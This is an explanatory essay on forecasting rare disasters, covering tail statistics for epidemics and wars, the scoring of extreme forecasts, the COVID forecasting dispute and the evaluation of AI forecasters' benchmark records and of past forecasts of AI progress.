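Even when the average is finite, a short record usually underestimates it. Suppose 99% of epidemics kill 10,000 people and 1% kill 10 million, for a true average of about 110,000. A record of 50 epidemics has a 60% chance of containing none of the large ones, and its average is then 10,000. If it contains any, its average is at least about 210,000. The errors balance out over many records, but a forecaster has only one. For a distribution in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, Taleb and colleagues calculate that the sample average needs about 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the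 average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

### What extreme value theory adds

Extreme value theory estimates the tail from the largest observations alone. It relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, whatever the smaller observations look like:

P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

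Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For a power law, ξ is 1/α, so the average is finite only if ξ is below 1.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the theory to 72 epidemics from 429 BC to COVID-19, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average was 4.9 million. They worked in three steps:

1. A plain fit implies an infinite average, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than there are. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, moved to infinity. This barely changes any figure far below the limit.
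2. They set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which about 25 epidemics exceeded, and estimated ξ at 1.62.
3. They converted the fitted curve back to the real scale. The average above the threshold rose from 13.9 million to 20.1 million, and the average for all epidemics from 4.9 million to about 7 million.

The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so values below 1 begin little more than one standard error from the estimate. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same 72 figures and accepted that they may fit a power law, but disputed the strength of that result. According to his institute, the CRM, he tested a truncated log-normal distribution, which does not have a fat tail, as an alternative.

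The evidence for wars is firmer. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and estimated ξ at about 1.5 to 1.6, with a standard error of 0.13. With deaths rescaled to today's population, the corrected average was 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample average, depending on the threshold. Old death tolls are unreliable. For example, the figure of 13 million for an eighth-century Chinese rebellion could be ten times too high. But when Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, the estimate of ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time.

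The theory's main assumptions are that the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded event and that future events come from the same process as past ones. Resampling cannot test either assumption. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everyone. The corrected average is an extrapolation, and it would be too low if the world has become more dangerous.

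### How long a peace has to last

The period since 1945 is often called the long peace. In an analysis first published in 2018, Clauset tested whether this period shows that large wars have become less likely (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). His data cover 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, and he counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began before 1940, an average of one every 6.2 years, but only five began from 1940 on, or one every 12.8 years.

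Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly drew new sizes for them at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, some period was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continue at the postwar rate, the pattern will not become statistically unusual for about another 100 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, that would happen only a few decades sooner. The same model, which assumes no change over time, gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a century.

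A record consistent with no change does not show that nothing changed. Clauset concludes only that any change was not dramatic, and other researchers disagree with him. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that found possible turning points around 1950 and 1965. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel retested his hypothesis using battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, because they wanted to know the risk to a random person. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. World population has grown so much that the adjustment nearly always makes violence appear to decline.

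In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset said the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before someone looking only at the number and size of wars could tell it from chance. He thought that data on where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten the wait. More years of the same data add evidence very slowly, so a different kind of data is more useful.

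### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

After a disaster, people praise the forecasters who predicted it and blame those who didn't. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and three years later a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Their acquittal became final in 2015. Newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened rewards people who always predict calamity.

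In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can see and a larger part that is luck. The informed forecaster predicts the visible part. An uninformed forecaster always predicts 0, the long-run average. An extremist predicts the visible part plus 2.5. The table shows each forecaster's mean squared error for all 10,000 outcomes and for the highest 5%.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% |
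|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who makes extreme predictions does by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome is usually extreme partly because luck raised it, and no forecaster could have known that in advance. Scoring only the disasters that occur creates the same problem for yes-or-no forecasts, because someone who always gives a 100% chance of disaster gets a perfect Brier score on those cases.

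An evaluator can avoid rewarding exaggerated forecasts by choosing which cases to score without looking at the outcomes, for example by scoring every year, or every case in which someone forecast a high risk. For quantities such as flood heights, some scores also emphasize extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above a chosen level, such as the chance of a flood over three meters, over four meters, and so on. This score has to include the years without floods.

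However, even these scores can be nearly the same for forecasts with very different far tails. Suppose one forecaster gives the right distribution of war deaths, which has a finite average. Another gives the same distribution but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the deaths come from a distribution with an infinite average, which makes the average of the whole forecast infinite. The two forecasts' probabilities differ by at most 0.0001 at any threshold, so the second forecaster's error adds at most 0.00000001 to the expected Brier score for that threshold.

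Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score even when their values of the tail index ξ are far apart. Scoring rules can still assess less extreme features, such as the loss that only 1% of years exceed, either alone or together with the average loss in those years. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events may take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

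### The dispute over COVID-19

In 2020 two groups of researchers agreed that forecasting had failed during the pandemic but disagreed about why. John Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but had received unreliable ones, while Nassim Taleb thought they should not base decisions on single-number forecasts at all (International Institute of Forecasters, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*, 2020).

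*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) collected forecasts that were far too high. New York's governor had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on April 10 it had 18,569 patients. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of its reopening, but 896 people died. The researchers blamed poor early data, models that assumed everyone mixes equally, and the attention that extreme forecasts tend to attract.

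Their best point is that a worst case should not guide policy forever. They accepted precautions at the start of an outbreak, when nobody knows how lethal or widespread a virus is. But precautions also do harm. For example, some people with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals. They argued that governments should abandon the exaggerated forecasts once researchers have measured who is at risk.

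Taleb and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence is dangerous when a threat multiplies. Ioannidis had compared the daily risk to people under 65 with that of driving to work. But an infected person infects others, whereas a car crash does not cause more crashes, so the collective risk can be enormous even when each person's risk is low. By the time deaths provide evidence, it is too late for cheap measures such as border quarantines and limits on gatherings where one person infects many.

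They add that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected toll. If 100 cases grow for 30 days at a continuous rate of either 10% or 20% a day, with equal chances, the result is about 2,000 or 40,000 cases, an average of 21,000. Growth at 15% would give only 9,000. They also point out that people reacted to the forecasts, which weakens the evidence from New York.

Ioannidis and colleagues also called the 72 epidemics a badly biased sample, because history records the worst outbreaks and thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues answered that the list probably contains most outbreaks of that size, and that the method is meant to study extremes.

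Both have a point, because they are estimating different things. Missing small outbreaks changes the estimated chance that a new outbreak will kill more than 200,000 people, but not the estimated shape of the tail above that level. About 25 of the 72 recorded epidemics passed it, or one in three, but if there were really 2,500 outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths, the chance would be one in 100. A government in the first weeks of an outbreak needs both estimates.

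Later evidence supports part of each argument. Ioannidis and colleagues counted about 410,000 deaths by June 2020, and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time when cases were growing fast.

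Forecasting ranges instead of single numbers does not fully solve the problem. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard". Early in an outbreak, the case for cheap precautions does not depend on an accurate forecast. That case weakens as the measures become more expensive and as evidence about the particular disease accumulates, and better data then matter more.

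### Evidence that does help

Because the disaster is too rare to count, a forecaster needs related events that are more common, such as near misses. Measuring how close each one came to disaster is more useful than counting them, which adds little, as the nuclear close calls showed. Dutch engineers, for example, applied extreme value theory to the highest recorded sea levels to decide how high to build dikes.

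Suppose the highest tide of the year exceeded 2 meters in 40 of the past 100 years and 2.5 meters in 10 of them. If each extra half meter continues to make such tides four times as rare, a 4-meter dike will overflow about once in 640 years, far longer than the record. The estimate will be wrong if the pattern changes above the highest recorded tide, and a half-meter rise in sea level would make an overflow four times as likely. In other fields, better reporting can make near misses seem more frequent even when the danger has not increased. Near misses are also of little use for estimating the chance of a disaster that would happen in some other way.

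Component failure rates help estimate the chance of a disaster that requires several things to go wrong at once. If a pump fails 1 time in 100, its backup 1 time in 100 and the operator 1 time in 10, all three fail together 1 time in 100,000. Engineers can estimate each rate from ordinary tests without waiting for the disaster. But this multiplication assumes the failures are independent. If a flood disables everything 1 time in 1,000, the total risk is about 100 times the calculated risk. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the nuclear plant's backup generators.

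Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, measured how much the fighting grew or shrank from one year to the next instead of counting large wars. This gave them 1,415 changes from civil wars alone. A tenfold rise in deaths was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Simulated wars built from such changes reproduced the historical range of war sizes, and versions without escalation produced too few large wars. The method explains how wars become large, but its forecasts of the final size of particular wars remained extremely uncertain. The study also had only 97 changes from wars between states, and for many longer conflicts the yearly figures were the total deaths divided evenly over the years.

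Records from other places can make up for a short local one. Fifty similar dams would provide the 331 quiet years in less than seven. This works only if the dams are comparable and fail independently. If one of them stands on a fault line, the average for all 50 is a poor guide to its risk. Fifty countries in the same pandemic are not independent, so they provide something closer to one case than 50. For global catastrophes, no records from other places exist.

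Physical limits show how bad a disaster could be, but not how likely it is. For example, a dam can release only the water behind it. Limits help most when they are close to the worst disaster people have already seen. For epidemics, the world's population is about 50 times the largest death toll in Cirillo and Taleb's data, so the limit makes the average death toll finite but leaves a very wide range of possible tolls. Limits can also change. In 1940 the weight of explosives an aircraft could carry limited the damage from a single bomb, but by 1945 atomic bombs had removed that limit.

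## Checking what an AI forecaster's track record shows

AI forecasters have much longer records than people who forecast wars or pandemics, because they can answer hundreds of questions every few weeks. By late 2026 some of these records looked as good as those of the best human forecasters. Before relying on such a record, a reader should check:

- which questions the system answered, and how far ahead
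- which people it competed with, and when they made their forecasts
- whether it could see a market price
- how much of the result could be luck
- which kinds of question nobody asked

The two main comparisons are ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus. Both use questions about events that have not happened yet, which, as the research group Epoch AI says of ForecastBench, removes the risk that a model saw the answers in training. The AIA team bases its claim to have matched superforecasters on old ForecastBench questions, where information from after the forecast date can leak in.

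| | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 per round, half from databases and half from prediction sites | 297 in spring 2026; professionals answered 99 of them |
| Human baseline | 39 superforecasters, once, in July 2024 | 10 professional forecasters, competing live |
| Same questions for people and AI | No | Yes |
| Human forecast visible to the AI | Yes, a market price | No, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts |
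| Latest result | Best AI systems 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 | Team of the top ten AI systems 0.26 points behind |

### Which questions, and how far ahead

Half the questions in each ForecastBench round are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The rest are market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute team behind the benchmark, calls market questions the better test in some ways, because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events.

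Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database can settle the first question and a temperature series the second. The company would rather take questions from people who have decisions to make.

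Many of the market questions are also easy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench and found that half of the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event priced near 0% does not happen, forecasts of 3% and 1% differ by only 0.0008 in Brier score, so such questions do little to separate good forecasters from average ones.

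A new system appears on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submitting forecasts and on the main one after 50 days, so its first ranking depends on events that resolved within weeks. The superforecasters' record includes outcomes up to two years after they forecast, so the institute's difficulty adjustment also has to correct for this difference in horizon. FutureEval's spring questions were short-term too, all resolving between January and May 2026. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15.

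These questions suit a forecaster that reads widely, for four reasons:

- The events are frequent, so the system can calculate a base rate instead of guessing one.
- The horizon is short, so much of what will decide the outcome has already happened or is on a calendar.
- The data are public, so a system that reads more of them has an advantage.
- The resolution is clear, so the system knows which figure to look for, and its builders can check many past answers and recalibrate.

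de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives examples from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with. For one question its system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He has also come to think that judgment matters less than he believed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. That argument is strongest where there are records to analyze.

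The scores fit this explanation. In July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. In FutureEval's spring round, the AI team outscored the professionals on the 21 numeric questions but trailed them on the 63 yes-or-no questions and the nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to conclude much from.

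### Who the people were, and when they forecast

ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In October 2026, Harford gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. The gap of 0.1 between the superforecasters and the best AI systems is a difference of about 0.0006 in Brier score, which is too small to be meaningful.

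The score of 68.9 is for the superforecasters' median forecast, though Harford calls it the typical superforecaster's score. The median is less noisy than a single person's forecast, so matching it is harder than matching one superforecaster.

The superforecasters made all their forecasts on July 21, 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare the two, the institute scores each market question against the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, ranks above them because it beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions.

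This comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters may have had a different mix of easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that correcting for this changed their score by less than 0.001. A change in the markets is harder to rule out. If traders now consult AI forecasters, recent prices may be harder to beat, and the comparison would understate how good the AI systems are.

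The index also changes when nobody's forecasts have. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell because the index adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen by 37%. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were published on the same date.

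Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally debate and revise. Taking the median of their forecasts reduces noise, which was much of the benefit of teamwork in the Good Judgment Project. But it cannot replace the evidence teammates would have shared or the revisions they would have made after new events. The 2024 baseline therefore probably understates what a team of superforecasters could do, though nobody has measured by how much.

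The Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of this criticism. It says that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no results by early December. If participants again work alone and give one forecast each, the new round will update the baseline but won't resolve the objection about teamwork.

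### Whether the forecaster could see a price

Each ForecastBench market question includes the price on its source site as of ten days before forecasts are due. Both the AI systems and the superforecasters saw this price, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

Ordinary models get most of their accuracy from the price. When the institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions, they score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so on average these models' adjustments to the price made the forecasts worse.

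Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, and 442 scored significantly worse. None scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system did, but luck alone would produce about two such results. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, so luck may have contributed to its score.

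The 442 scored worse than the price on the due date, whereas Dominus describes them as scoring worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was ten days more recent and had a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the price the entrants saw. An entrant who copied the visible price exactly would therefore trail by about 0.008 and could end up among the 442. It is fairer to compare the published scores with the visible price, and 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard, or 75%, did no better than a copier would have.

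The result does not show that the systems copied the prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which would be surprising if it had ignored them. But a system can also get close to the price by looking up a newer one or by drawing the same conclusion from the same news. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so nobody can tell from the scores which of these happened.

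A forecaster that loses to the market can still improve on it in combination. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.10, the AI's is 0.12, and their misses on the same questions multiply together to an average of 0.09. A forecast that gives the market three-quarters of the weight and the AI one-quarter then scores

0.75² × 0.10 + 0.25² × 0.12 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0975,

which is better than either alone. This happens whenever the two forecasters' misses differ enough. The AIA team reported such a result on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, where its system trailed the market but an average of the two beat it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, reaches the opposite conclusion for leading language models over 25 ForecastBench rounds. The AIA system does far more searching than a plain model, which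 could explain the difference.

Central bank decisions raise the same issue. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. By its own explanation, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions, for example by keeping their forecast of a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 on one decision, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight a year, so this evidence is also limited.

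People often want an AI forecast because no market covers their question. A score earned with access to market prices is little evidence of how well the system will forecast such questions, and the superforecasters' score on market questions has the same limitation. Buyers would learn more from the system's record on questions without a market price.

### How much could be luck

In the institute's test, Cassi's system and several from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The superforecasters' margin over the market could plausibly be anything from 0.002 to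 0.035, a range about seven times as wide as the gap between them and Cassi.

AI forecasters have still improved quickly. In October 2025, when superforecasters were clearly ahead, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described a disagreement over how long AI would take to match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's guess looks much better now.

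FutureEval avoids the problem of the old baseline because professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. It picks the AI systems using other questions, so luck on the shared ones cannot influence the choice. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, minus 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the professionals gave. If the AI team gave 50% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 60%, the AI team scores about −18.

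| Season | AI team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports for the summer gap of 0.26 points. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap, but its interval is wider and is compatible with a modest lead for either side. If the professionals really are 1.25 points better, as the spring average suggests, it would take about 840 questions like the 99 in the spring round for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

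Other figures from the same tournaments favor the professionals. In spring they outscored the AI team on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if the teams were equally good, but when the AI team won, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. By summer, professionals held only the top four places and six of the top ten. The individual rankings are more relevant to anyone who plans to use a single AI system, since the team result also reflects the benefit of averaging. Adding more systems to a team did not always help, and a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.1 in the summer.

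Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as finding that professionals led "by a large margin". That was true of the results through mid-2025, but the 2026 rounds have made it out of date.

Some newer results are weaker evidence than they seem. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer Cup, including first. De Neufville compares such open contests to exhibition matches, and when there are many entrants, the leaders are ahead partly because of luck. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

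Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in the undecided Alaska race. No AI system took part. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for about three-quarters of the gap. Democrats won all three on the same night, so a single national swing could explain most of the superforecasters' advantage.

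### What the record leaves out

Neither comparison tests forecasts for the distant future, and both include few of the questions that decision makers ask forecasters. Many of those questions are conditional, such as how likely a recession is if a government raises tariffs. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, who talked to researchers there, the systems did not seem to fully understand the concept.

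The researchers expect AI to improve gradually at conditional questions. In November 2026 they thought it was still worse than top superforecasters, and they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They were working on a new benchmark that would give a better measure within a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, although nobody has published a good test of them yet.

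Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a question whose condition never comes true has no outcome. Detecting a five-point bias takes 400 scored questions, so if each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, the forecaster must answer 4,000.

An accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect an action has, as with the towns that take precautions because people are already ill. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic election win would harm the economy. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being weak before the vote. Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 30% if it is strong. The next year is bad 70% of the time after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins.

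In this example, the winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a bad year is still 52% if Democrats win and 28% if Republicans do, because a weak economy makes both a Democratic win and a bad year more likely. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they would mislead a voter who took the difference between them as the effect of the vote.

The remedy is to forecast each combination separately and then weight the combinations by how common each starting point is, not by how often it accompanies a given winner:

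0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, for either party.

Real cases have many such background factors, and ten yes-or-no factors already make 1,024 combinations. No panel of people would forecast them all, but an AI system can at a modest cost. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The method gives the right answer only if the list of factors includes everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and the forecaster has to judge whether it does without being able to check.

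*Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, recommends a different tool when customers control the condition, such as how much to fund a project. That tool forecasts the outcome under each choice, assuming the customer intervenes. The distinction is correct, but it does not show that the causal forecasts are accurate. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the choice the customer rejected.

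Nobody can observe the true chance of a real-world event, so the Forecasting Research Institute plans to test AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as often as they like. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true chance, which lets them measure the errors in an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts separately.

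A game has fixed rules that a model can learn, so scores from the game will not carry over to tariffs or elections. The researchers hope that the differences between the three kinds of forecast will carry over. If a system forecasts the game well but is poor at estimating the effect of changing one decision, that would be a good reason to distrust its advice on real policies. Good estimates of those effects in the game would be only preliminary evidence in its favor.

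## Past forecasts of AI progress and disagreements about AI risk

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until such AI arrives or the forecast's deadline passes. But people have forecast smaller steps for years, and many of those questions have resolved. Most forecasts of AI capabilities were too low, while forecasts of AI's effects on business and public opinion were wrong in both directions, some too high and others too low.

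### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, 38 of which had resolved by the time of the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results in AI.

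| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind them all. If they had been, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The chance of several events all happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the combined chance was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts'.

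The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to underrate new technology therefore does not explain their errors about AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. But everyone had access to the trend data, so at least some of the error came from judgment.

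### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
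| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

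The median revenue forecast was too low because the survey's starting figure was outdated and revenue grew faster than many respondents expected. The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, or about $16 billion. The same multiple of Epoch AI's figure is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from the growth rate, because revenue grew 4.8-fold and many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year.

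The Cybench miss looks more like poor judgment. Epoch AI concluded from the written explanations that some respondents did not extend the trend and others overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise.

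A few respondents ignored evidence in the survey itself. The highest possible scores on RE-Bench's seven tasks average 1.82, but they forecast more than that.

### Forecasts for 2026

In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists what he and others got wrong at the time. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

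Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. This error came mostly from a lack of information. He also failed to appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected this modeling error with the data he had. He says his forecasts improved once he had fixed both problems.

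The FrontierMath forecast also suggests that judgment was at fault. The AI Digest's respondents had less evidence than Todd had in August, yet they predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly.

The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical problems each with a $1 million prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

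Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 result that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can sometimes "blow up". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

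Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that all the steps had passed several proof-checkers.

One event cannot show that a 7% forecast was wrong, but Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, which makes the September result hard to dismiss as a lucky exception. The forecasters had seen AI's rapid gains on mathematics tests, but those who gave low numbers argued that an Olympiad problem takes a student an afternoon and uses known techniques, while a Millennium Problem can take up a whole career. Todd, too, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and better data on test scores would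 not have corrected that belief.

### Forecasts that were too fast

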